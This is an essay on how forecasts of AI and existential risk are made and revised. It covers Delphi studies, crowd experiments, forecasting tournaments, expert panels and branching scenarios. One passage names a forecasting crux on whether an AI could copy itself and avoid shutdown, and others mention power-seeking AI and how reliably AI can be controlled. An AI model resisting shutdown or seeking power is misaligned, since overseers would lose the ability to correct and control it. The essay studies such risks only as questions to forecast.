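Reviews of Delphi experiments in the 1990s disagreed about whether the method improves accuracy. Fred Woudenberg, in *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991), found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgments. He attributed its consensus mainly to the pressure to conform that comes from showing every participant the group statistic. Gene Rowe and George Wright, in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), tallied the results of studies that compared Delphi with other methods. In 12 studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of individuals who had not interacted. They were less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two.

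If Delphi made no difference, a split of 12 to 2 or better would happen less than 1% of the time. But counting wins ignores their size, and journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no difference. Rowe and Wright also partly support Woudenberg's case, since they found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. They objected that laboratory versions often used students and gave them only a number as feedback, while Delphi's inventors had intended it for experts who exchange reasons. The experiments may therefore underrate Delphi, but this is not evidence that the full version works better.

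Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong published a larger comparison in 2011. Their 227 participants worked in 44 groups, which used face-to-face meetings, Delphi, prediction markets or nominal groups (people write down answers alone, discuss them and then answer again privately). Each group estimated ten factual percentages. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four methods. Delphi beat the meetings on two questions and matched them on the other eight. Markets did worse than the meetings on three questions and never beat them. Delphi was also more accurate than a simple average of the participants' earlier estimates, while markets and nominal groups improved little on that average. So there is decent evidence that a second round helps, though the evidence that Delphi is the best way to run it is weak.

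### Why two experiments on social influence disagreed

Lorenz and colleagues found that their Swiss participants' answers converged without a significant fall in the group's error, and concluded that social influence undermines the wisdom of crowds. Participants saw the mean of all twelve answers, every individual answer, or nothing, with the order of these conditions randomized across sessions. When they saw others' answers, the truth lay about one place further from the middle of the twelve ranked answers than when they saw nothing. A minister who took the range of answers influenced in this way as the range of possibilities would be more likely to exclude the true answer.

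By the identity, a much smaller spread with the same group error means that individuals must have improved. Simon Farrell reanalysed the data in 2011 and found that they had. "Undermines" is therefore too strong if the aim is better-informed people, though it fairly describes what happened to the range.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, reached the opposite conclusion about the group. They recruited 1,360 people online and randomly assigned them to networks of 40 or to control groups who revised alone. Participants estimated quantities from images, such as the calories in a plate of food. Those in networks then saw the average answer of the people they were connected to, and revised twice. In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of connections, the group's estimate became more accurate. In centralised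 networks, where one member had far more connections than the rest, it was as likely to get worse as better.

Network structure explains the difference between those two kinds of network, but not why Becker's decentralised networks improved and the Swiss groups did not, because the Swiss participants were also equals who all received the same information. In his dissertation, Becker argues that Lorenz and colleagues had too few groups (24 in each condition) to detect an effect of the size he would expect.

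The feedback also differed. Lorenz and colleagues showed participants the arithmetic mean, which a few enormous guesses had inflated, but measured the group's error by the geometric mean, which was too low on every question. The feedback therefore raised people's answers, which happened to move them towards the truth, and the group's error fell slightly. On a question that people tend to overestimate, the same feedback would have made the group less accurate. So we can't tell from this experiment what a better-chosen summary, such as the median, would have done.

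Becker's explanation of the improvement resembles Dalkey's. If accurate people give more weight to their own answers, they influence others more than others influence them, and the mean moves towards the truth. Pilgrim and Becker cite several experiments in which more accurate people did rely less on others. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using differences in how people respond to others to improve the collective estimate. This makes sense where resistance is a sign of knowledge, but an organiser has to check that first, because some people resist out of vanity.

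Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation, the concentration of influence in a few people, the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that whether equal or unequal influence works better depends on the first answers. Equal influence did better when these roughly followed a bell curve, and unequal influence did better when a few guesses were enormous, because such guesses dominate a plain average but a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to have made one.

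Whether unequal influence helps a group can depend on how success is measured. Suppose the truth is 100, nine people say 80 and one says 1,280, so the mean is 200. If one person, chosen at random, gets a third of the influence and the rest is divided equally among all ten, there is a 90% chance that this person said 80, which moves the group's answer to 160, and a 10% chance that they said 1,280, which moves it to 560. Unequal influence therefore brings the group closer to the truth 90% of the time, which is how Almaatouq and colleagues scored it in their model, but it raises the expected squared error from 10,000 to 24,400. They acknowledge that the choice of measure matters. An organiser could avoid this risk by taking the median, which is 80.

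Rounds after the first revision may add little accuracy. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, participants in groups of six guessed proportions over three rounds. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median error fell from 11.9 in the first round to 10.0 in the second and 9.8 in the third.

### Numbers or reasons

Delphi's defenders expect much of its benefit to come from the exchange of reasons, which can bring in facts that a median doesn't show. There is less experimental support for this than one would expect. Dalkey ran a three-round experiment in which some students whose answers fell outside the middle half had to give their reasons, and the group saw a summary of them. A control group saw only numbers. Sharing reasons did not make the group's answers more accurate or increase the improvement between rounds. This is a weak test, though, because the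 students had few good reasons to share when guessing the number of telephones in Africa.

Later experiments had slightly more favorable results. In 1974 Roger Best found that a Delphi group that saw reasons as well as numbers was more accurate than one that saw only numbers, but on just one of two questions. In 1996 Rowe and Wright found that people who received reasons were less likely to change their forecasts than people who received a median or no feedback, but the changes they did make tended to improve their forecasts. This would make sense if people move toward a median whether or not it is right, but respond to an argument only when it persuades them. Researchers who judge feedback by how much forecasts converge will therefore prefer medians, even though reasons are the better kind of feedback.

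Live discussion lets people challenge a reason immediately, but it also gives talkative people more influence. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) uses a network model to explain why discussion is sometimes more accurate than an exchange of numbers and sometimes less. Unequal influence helps only when the dominant person pulls the average towards the truth. The odds of that depend on what everyone believed beforehand, so the same meeting format could improve one panel's forecasts and worsen another's.

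The IDEA protocol combines discussion with private final answers. Anca Hanea and colleagues tested it on geopolitical questions in a forecasting tournament, and researchers who use the protocol cite their study as evidence that discussion improves accuracy. In a 2018 test by Victoria Hemming and colleagues, 76 people randomly divided into eight groups forecast 14 physical and biological outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef, before and after discussion. The team scored both sets of estimates once the outcomes were known. Pooled judgments were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and both improved after discussion. But every group held a discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from answering twice.

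### Teams and small updates in a forecasting tournament

The best evidence on real forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. From 2011 to 2015 it competed in a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections, treaties and border clashes, and could update them until a question closed. Most questions resolved within months.

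In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to work alone, to see what a crowd of others had forecast, or to work in online teams that could share information and argue. The teams did best. Tetlock and Dan Gardner, in *Superforecasting* (2015), put their average advantage over individuals working alone at 23%. Because assignment was random, teamwork itself must have caused most of the difference. It is harder to say which part of teamwork helped, since team members saw each other's numbers, reasons and news articles, and may also have worked harder because teammates were watching.

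The project then put the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams, and these superforecasters did even better in the following years. This evidence is weaker because the team members were chosen for their skill, not at random. Luck should have faded in the second year, so their continued success suggests that they were skilled and that the teams may have helped. But it doesn't show how much working together added.

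Pavel Atanasov and colleagues also compared teams with prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Over two seasons, more than 2,400 randomly assigned participants forecast 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than a simple mean of the forecasts people submitted directly. Team forecasts beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and recalibrated the aggregate. A panel that takes a plain average may lose some of what its members have learnt from one another.

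In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov and colleagues used over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions to study how individuals revised. The most accurate forecasters updated often and in small steps. Less skilled ones tended either to repeat their first forecast or to make rare, large changes. But nobody assigned forecasters to take small steps, so the study doesn't show that doing so improves accuracy. The researchers traced the advantage of small-step updaters to their better first forecasts, which matter because someone who starts at 70% on an event that happens needs to move less than someone who starts at 20%. A poor forecaster told to move in small steps might just stay wrong for longer. Much of this updating was also a response to news, so the results offer little guidance on what people should do on seeing a panel's median.

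### From almanac facts to AI

Dalkey thought almanac questions resembled forecasts in the ways that mattered, because his students didn't know the answers but knew something relevant. He noted that a few experiments with short-range forecasts had given similar results, but he wanted better-controlled tests. The comparison with the Good Judgment Project is reasonable for AI questions that resolve within a year or so, such as whether a company will release a certain model by June, because well-informed people can find relevant evidence and will soon learn how accurate their forecasts were.

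The comparison is much weaker for a question such as when machines will be able to do every job. In the experiments, groups improved largely because the people who knew more changed their answers less. If no one on an AI panel knows better than anyone else what will happen in 2045, the people who stick to their answers are merely confident, and whoever influences the group may make its forecast more or less accurate. Feedback would still bring extreme individuals closer to the mean, which makes their forecasts more accurate on average, but this doesn't help an organiser who publishes only the aggregate.

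Shared errors are another problem. AI specialists read the same papers, follow the same companies and often know each other. If they all trust one trend too much, their answers will be close together and wrong in the same direction. The variance term in the identity is then small, so the group's error is almost as large as the average individual's. Showing the panel its own median can't reveal the mistake and will probably make everyone more confident. An outsider with an argument might help if the procedure gives the others a reason to listen.

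Enormous guesses also cause problems when people forecast dates. If an organiser shows participants the mean forecast date for an AI milestone, one or two extreme answers may largely determine that date.

Studies also differ in how long participants have to discuss their forecasts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) used the IDEA protocol, which already had some support from tests on geopolitics and coral reefs, to ask cybersecurity experts how much language models would help criminals write malware. For each of five questions, the experts had seven and a half minutes to answer alone, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. After the workshop, the team found that two experts had misread the question and excluded their answers. The discussion was supposed to catch such misunderstandings, but it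 lasted only five minutes. Members of the Good Judgment Project's teams could argue for weeks, as could participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked specialists and superforecasters to change one another's minds about AI and other dangers.

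## Do people who forecast AI change their minds, and in the right direction?

Specialists and skilled forecasters who spent months arguing about the dangers of AI mostly changed their forecasts little. New evidence seems to have changed forecasts more than argument has, usually towards faster progress, but forecasters still underestimated progress on several measures of AI capability. So far, we can check whether revisions made forecasts more accurate only for short-range questions.

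### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of argument took place between June and October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, Philip Tetlock's research team asked for explanations that would persuade others to change their views in the right direction. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other dangers to humanity. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the four stages:

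1. Each participant forecast alone.
2. Superforecasters joined online teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and could revise their forecasts.
3. Each team of superforecasters merged with a team of experts. After a second debate, everyone could revise again.
4. The merged teams saw other teams' forecasts and discussions, and their members could revise one last time.

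The organisers collected forecasts at every stage, so they could see whether people responded to their own side or to the other one. The design Clancy describes has no control group that answered repeatedly without discussion.

Accuracy is hard to reward when the question is about 2100. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For some other questions they used reciprocal scoring, which pays participants for predicting what other participants will forecast. If the others' median is 4%, someone who predicted 5% earns more than someone who predicted 20%, whatever either believes about the risk. This rewards people for understanding the other side, but a group that shares a mistake can score very well. Participants could also earn money by writing explanations that persuaded others.

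Some readers suspected that these incentives lowered the forecasts of extinction, since nobody could collect a prize after human extinction. The blog Astral Codex Ten replied that most of the money was for other things, and that forecasting a 3% rather than a 0.4% chance of extinction would hardly affect anyone's reputation if humanity survived.

### How far the forecasts moved

Experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely after the debate. The median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, with the median expert giving a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI and the median superforecaster 0.38%. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran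 the tournament, reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite the payments for persuasion.

Experts did change their minds on at least one AI question, which asked what the most expensive training run would cost in 2030. Their forecasts started well above the superforecasters' and fell after discussion, while the superforecasters' rose by less. The experts now seem to have moved in the wrong direction. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives final medians for 2024 of $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. Within a year of the tournament, Astral Codex Ten cited a leaked figure of $63 million for GPT-4, and the training costs of leading models have since risen much further. The teams argued for low figures partly on the grounds that costs had been stable for years and companies were cutting budgets.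 These arguments were reasonable in 2022, but they persuaded experts whose initial forecasts had been closer to the truth.

Participants have offered several explanations for the lack of convergence. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions. They asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59. He would have preferred to argue about a few cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger question, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Others who commented on the Institute's announcement blamed the format, a written comment thread. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details of their own forecast. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out,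 compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who remained may well have been the most committed to their views.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, give the less flattering explanation that forecasters mostly look for support for what they already believe, especially on questions that will be answered too late for a wrong forecast to harm their reputations. Had they weighed evidence impartially, they should have learnt something from four months of discussion with well-informed opponents. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

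But people can consider the evidence and still keep the same forecast. The superforecasters may have accepted much of what the experts told them about AI progress without accepting that it would end in extinction. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Their median probability of extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the experts' figure. So persuading them that powerful AI was coming would not have closed the gap.

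### What the first scores show

Clancy called the tournament's forecasts the gold standard for estimating the future risk of biological catastrophe, because participants had time, incentives and access to expertise. By mid-2025, the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's questions (they count 172 in total, presumably because many of the 59 asked about several dates). Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred:

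| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, though not well. On the Olympiad question, their forecast of 8.6% has a Brier score of about 0.84, and the forecast of 2.3% has a score of about 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

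The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. This counts against the conclusion that experts understand AI better than superforecasters do. The experts' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The four AI outcomes are also much weaker evidence than four independent successes would be, because better language models would raise all the scores at once.

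Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. Many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and the rules are hard to beat on those, though assuming no change would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks.

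The median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, and none that they beat the trend.

None of these comparisons shows whether the discussion helped, because the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results does not compare first and final forecasts. The median forecast may have become more accurate over the months of debate, or it may have been just as accurate at the start.

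Accuracy on the resolved questions also does not settle which camp is right about extinction, because it had almost no correlation with participants' long-term forecasts of risk. The most accurate quarter of participants did not favour either camp.

### Two camps look for their cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and a single subject. It set up an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and gave them eight weeks of reading, written discussion and video calls. The worried participants were domain experts referred by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the effective altruism community. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried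 participant 31.

Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to news rather than to the sceptics' arguments. They said that policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. People recruited for holding extreme views also tend to give less extreme answers when asked again.

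The two groups then looked for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said that a real demonstration would sway them in a way that theoretical arguments had not. If there were no such finding by 2030, the worried group would become somewhat less worried. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

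A crux can be important to both sides and still do little to narrow their disagreement. Suppose a worried forecaster gives a dangerous demonstration a 50% chance. She would put the risk of catastrophe at 35% if it happened and 15% if it didn't, so her current forecast is 25%. A sceptic gives the demonstration a 10% chance and would put the risk at 5.5% with it and 0.5% without it, so his forecast is 1%. The gap between them is 24 points. The demonstration would widen it to 29.5 points, because she would move further than he would, and its absence would narrow it to 14.5. At a 30% chance, midway between their estimates, the expected gap is 19 points. On average, each expects the other's forecast to move closer and their own to stay the same. If they agreed on how likely the demonstration was, nobody who shared that estimate could expect the gap to shrink.

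The researchers point out that a question which would do much to end a long dispute probably doesn't exist, since people who knew of one would already disagree less. They found that the most useful questions for one camp were often of little interest to the other. The worried participants wanted to know about progress in making AI systems do what their developers intend, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. The Institute's related work on conditional trees links such questions.

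### Why the camps stayed apart

The Forecasting Research Institute found moderate evidence that participants listened to each other, even though their forecasts barely moved. They put in many hours, and each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately. The result also weakens the complaint that the 2022 tournament failed because of its slow comment threads and long list of questions, since the second study fixed much of that. But the study was small, and some participants might have needed months in the same room to change their minds.

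The camps' short-term forecasts accounted for little of their disagreement, so waiting a few years to see who was right may not settle it. The camps also had almost identical forecasts for an AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance by 2100, and the median worried participant gave it 88%.

They differed much more over what would follow. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the worried group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, of at least one severe outcome within the next thousand years, from a list that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Much of the dispute about 2100 was therefore about speed. A sceptic who put the risk by 2100 at 0.12% could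 still regard AI as a serious long-term danger, and some objected to the label "sceptic" for this reason.

The two groups may also have continued to disagree because their general outlooks differed. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the history of other species, many of which died out after a more intelligent one arrived. The worried group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics distrusted as a guide to the future. We cannot learn from observing AI in 2030 which outlook works better for forecasting 2100.

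Loyalty to a group may also affect whether people revise their forecasts. For both camps, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds. The researchers think this is mostly because people would take such a change as a sign of important new information, but they could not separate this from deference to peers.

### A panel that answers again

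The Institute has also studied how people revise their forecasts as evidence arrives. In May 2023, after GPT-4 came out, it went back to a few of the 2022 participants, who mostly kept their forecasts, according to Astral Codex Ten. Since June 2025 it has studied revision more systematically by surveying a panel of 339 experts every month, as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer as comparison groups.

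For many quantities, panellists give their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, which lets the researchers separate each expert's uncertainty from the disagreement between experts. In the first three surveys, uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for about half of the total variation. Panellists also write their reasons, which may later show what caused a revision.

The first repeated question asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Panellists spread their probabilities over the levels. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered it in the summer of 2025 and again about nine months later. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and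 the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Individuals moved more than these averages suggest. While 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level, so most of the large moves cancelled out. Some panellists may have read the same news in opposite ways, and others may have forgotten their first answer and given a slightly random second one. Asking some of them again after a week, when little had happened, would show how much of the movement was noise. This question also can't show whether the revisions were right, because no official source will report which level AI has reached in 2040.

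Other forecasts by the panel are easier to check, and early results bear on two of them. One concerns METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In April and May 2026, panellists forecast the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was above the public's median and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

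The other concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In 2025 the median expert expected AI systems to score 75% on its first three tiers by 2030, and only 23% of experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. In September 2026 QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the fourth and hardest tier. A system that solves nearly all of the hardest tier has very probably passed 75% on the three easier tiers covered by the forecast, about four years early.

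Superforecasters may also have become less sceptical of AI than they were in 2022. In the 2026 survey, their median date for AI to reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. Their median year for artificial general intelligence was 2047, and the experts' was 2050. The people and questions differ from those in the tournament, so this is only weak evidence of a change.

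### Surveys of different researchers

The best-known evidence that AI researchers have moved towards earlier dates comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that the combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The researchers fit a curve to each person's answers, average the curves and take the year in which the average reaches 50%, so these years are not medians, although people often call them that.

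Forecasts moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving one year earlier over the previous six years. This looks like a response to ChatGPT and GPT-4, but the two surveys used separate samples, so a difference in who answered could explain some of the change. The 2023 survey had about four times as many participants and drew on six publication venues instead of two. Grace and colleagues found no notable effect from adding the new venues, but they could not rule out that the researchers who chose to answer in 2023, an exciting year for AI, differed from those who had answered in 2022.

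In 2023, the 50% point was 34 years away when the question fixed the years and 17 when it fixed the probabilities, a bigger difference than the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But both forms had equal weight in each survey, so the form of the question can't explain that change. Even the 34-year figure is shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022, so the researchers who answered in 2023 probably expected faster progress.

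Their forecasts for particular tasks moved far less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average shift was one year earlier. It is odd that the expected date for machines to take over every task moved 13 years earlier when the dates for individual tasks moved so little. Respondents may have become more optimistic about tasks the surveys didn't list, or their answers about all tasks may reflect a general mood more than a calculation.

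Wording can have an even larger effect on very small probabilities. In a public survey connected with the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and were given different examples. No debate among the tournament's participants had nearly as large an effect.

### Benchmarks that arrived early

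In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, published forecasts he had commissioned from the forecasting platform Hypermind. The best score on the MATH benchmark was then about 7%, and the forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025. The score in June 2022 was 50%, so AI systems had made nearly four years of expected progress in one year. On the MMLU benchmark, the forecasters expected 57% and the result was about 67%. But progress was slightly slower than they had predicted on a test of whether image classifiers could resist deliberate interference.

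Steinhardt compared several groups' forecasts for the following year. By his account, both he and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were well calibrated for June 2023. Hypermind's general forecasters had not corrected for the first surprise, and again expected too little progress and were too confident. The participants in the 2022 tournament made their forecasts for MATH just as the 50% result became public, and still gave low probabilities to the results that followed.

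The Institute's study of biological risk, published in July 2025, found an even larger gap between forecasts and test results. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when a language model would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2034. The researchers worked with SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, to compare models with human teams, and found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already matched a top team.

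The same experts had also put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if a model reached that level on the test. By their own account, the result should have raised their estimate fivefold. A conditional forecast records in advance how someone intends to revise, so organisers can check later whether they did. The experts might have a good reason not to revise. Some may have pictured a model that was useful in a real laboratory, and a written test could turn out to be a poor measure of that usefulness.

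### A test for sound updating

We don't always have to wait for outcomes to find faults in the way people revise. If a forecaster is using all her information, she can't predict the direction of her own next revision. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance today but expects to say 40% next month should say 40% now. She may expect to change her mind, but the possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, have to cancel out:

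expected revised probability = current probability

An example from the Forecasting Research Institute satisfies this condition. A worried participant gives catastrophe a 25% chance and a crux a 20% chance. If the crux comes true, she would lower her forecast of catastrophe to 6.2%, and if not, she would raise it to 29.7%. The weighted average, 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%, is her original 25%.

A second condition follows, which Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed into a statistical test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability. It is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and falls to zero when p is 0 or 100%. It is also the Brier score that a calibrated forecaster should expect. For a sound forecaster,

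expected squared movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

To prove this, let p be the current probability and q the revised one. Since q equals p on average, the average of (q − p)² is the average of q², minus p². The average fall in uncertainty, from p − p² to q − q², is the same quantity. In the example, the expected squared movement is 0.2 × 0.188² + 0.8 × 0.047², or about 0.0088. Uncertainty also falls by 0.0088, from 0.1875 to an average of 0.1787. A forecaster who expects to move a lot should therefore also expect to become more accurate.

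Suppose three forecasters each give an event a 50% chance, and then news makes it certain. The first goes straight to 100%, so her squared movement is 0.25, which equals the reduction in uncertainty. The second goes to 75% and reaches 100% a month later, so his squared movement is only 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125. He reacted too slowly, and anyone who knew his habit could have predicted the second step. The third goes to 80%, back to 50% and then to 100%, for a total squared movement of 0.43. Over many questions, too little movement suggests that people are slow to react, and too much suggests that they overreact to news that tells them little. A single question can't show either, because movement should equal the reduction in uncertainty only on average.

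### What a run of earlier dates can show

AI forecasts that keep moving in one direction look like the second forecaster's. The Hypermind forecasters of 2021, the tournament participants of 2022, the biosecurity experts of 2025 and the members of the expert panel all underestimated how fast AI systems would progress on tests. People who expect to be surprised in the same way next year should raise their forecasts now.

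The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. The forecasts came from different people, so no individual failed the test repeatedly. The outcomes also share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so one surprise can make a dozen forecasts look slow. And for any event that eventually happens, the forecast probability must rise overall to 100%, even if every forecaster reasoned perfectly. To find out whether people react too slowly, researchers have to include questions on which the expected progress never came, such as those about direct air capture.

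The two conditions apply to probabilities and means but not to medians, which complicates forecasts of dates. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that some capability will arrive in 2030 and a 40% chance that it will arrive in 2050. Her median is 2030. If she is about to learn which year is right, her median has a 60% chance of staying at 2030 and a 40% chance of moving to 2050, so it will move eight years later on average. Her mean is 2038 and has no expected change. A survey designed to test for sound updating should therefore ask the same people repeatedly for the chance that an event will happen by a fixed year.

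The passing of time also pushes forecast dates later. If a forecaster thinks an event is equally likely in each of the next ten years, her mean date is year 5.5. After one year without the event, and with no other news, it is year 6. If her forecast moves earlier instead, that suggests she saw evidence that the event would come sooner, though it doesn't show that she weighed the evidence correctly. Daniel Kokotajlo's move to a later date, from about 2027 to about 2030, could be just as sound.

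Even if forecasters were shown to consistently underestimate progress on benchmarks, we would not know how far to move a date for machines that can do every job. Benchmarks measure performance on fixed sets of questions, and forecasters disagree about how far those scores are from general ability. If scores on MATH and FrontierMath rose faster than forecast, it is reasonable to expect the same of the next benchmark. Bringing forward a date for full automation by the same proportion requires a further argument about how benchmark scores relate to work, which is what timeline models are for.

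## How is a branching scenario about AI built?

Branching scenarios describe how the world might reach full automation, which a forecast date alone does not. They are stories that split at stated points into alternative courses of events. Writers build them in two main ways. Some choose a few uncertain factors, such as the pace of AI progress and relations between the United States and China, and write a story for each of several contrasting combinations of outcomes. Others start from the present and keep asking what would happen next until they reach a decision that could go either way.

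### Crossing uncertain drivers

*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes a simple case of the first method. A Canadian think tank and the Canadian government held a one-day workshop in March 2025 for about 30 officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The organisers used three drivers: how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are close to the frontier. Two of their five scenarios assume AI that far exceeds human ability and remains under control. The main danger is war if several rivals have this AI, and global tyranny if a single actor does.

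The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, crossed many more drivers in a project that ran from August 2024 to April 2025. Its staff began with 25 factors that could change important policy decisions and kept nine. They mostly dropped factors they saw as causes or effects of others, such as job losses, which depend on how capable AI agents become. They turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. For example, "Automated AI R&D" meant that AI agents could make AI research at least three times faster.

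Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹, or 512, combinations of answers. The staff compared answers in pairs and triplets and discarded combinations they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, they ruled out an escalating US–Chinese race without automated AI research because they doubted AI would become a national security priority without such automation. The four rules they describe, applied strictly, leave 210 combinations. The staff then merged the remaining combinations into about ten stories, so most of the narrowing came from their judgment about which futures were alike.

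One of the four rules removed futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The Centre found these futures less useful for policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, but did not think them unlikely. Readers therefore can't treat the share of bad endings in such a set as a probability. Another rule removed futures in which there is no international treaty, one developer is at least a year ahead of all others, and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. The last two conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American but can both hold if it is Chinese, so the rule also excludes futures without a treaty in which a Chinese developer leads by a year or more.

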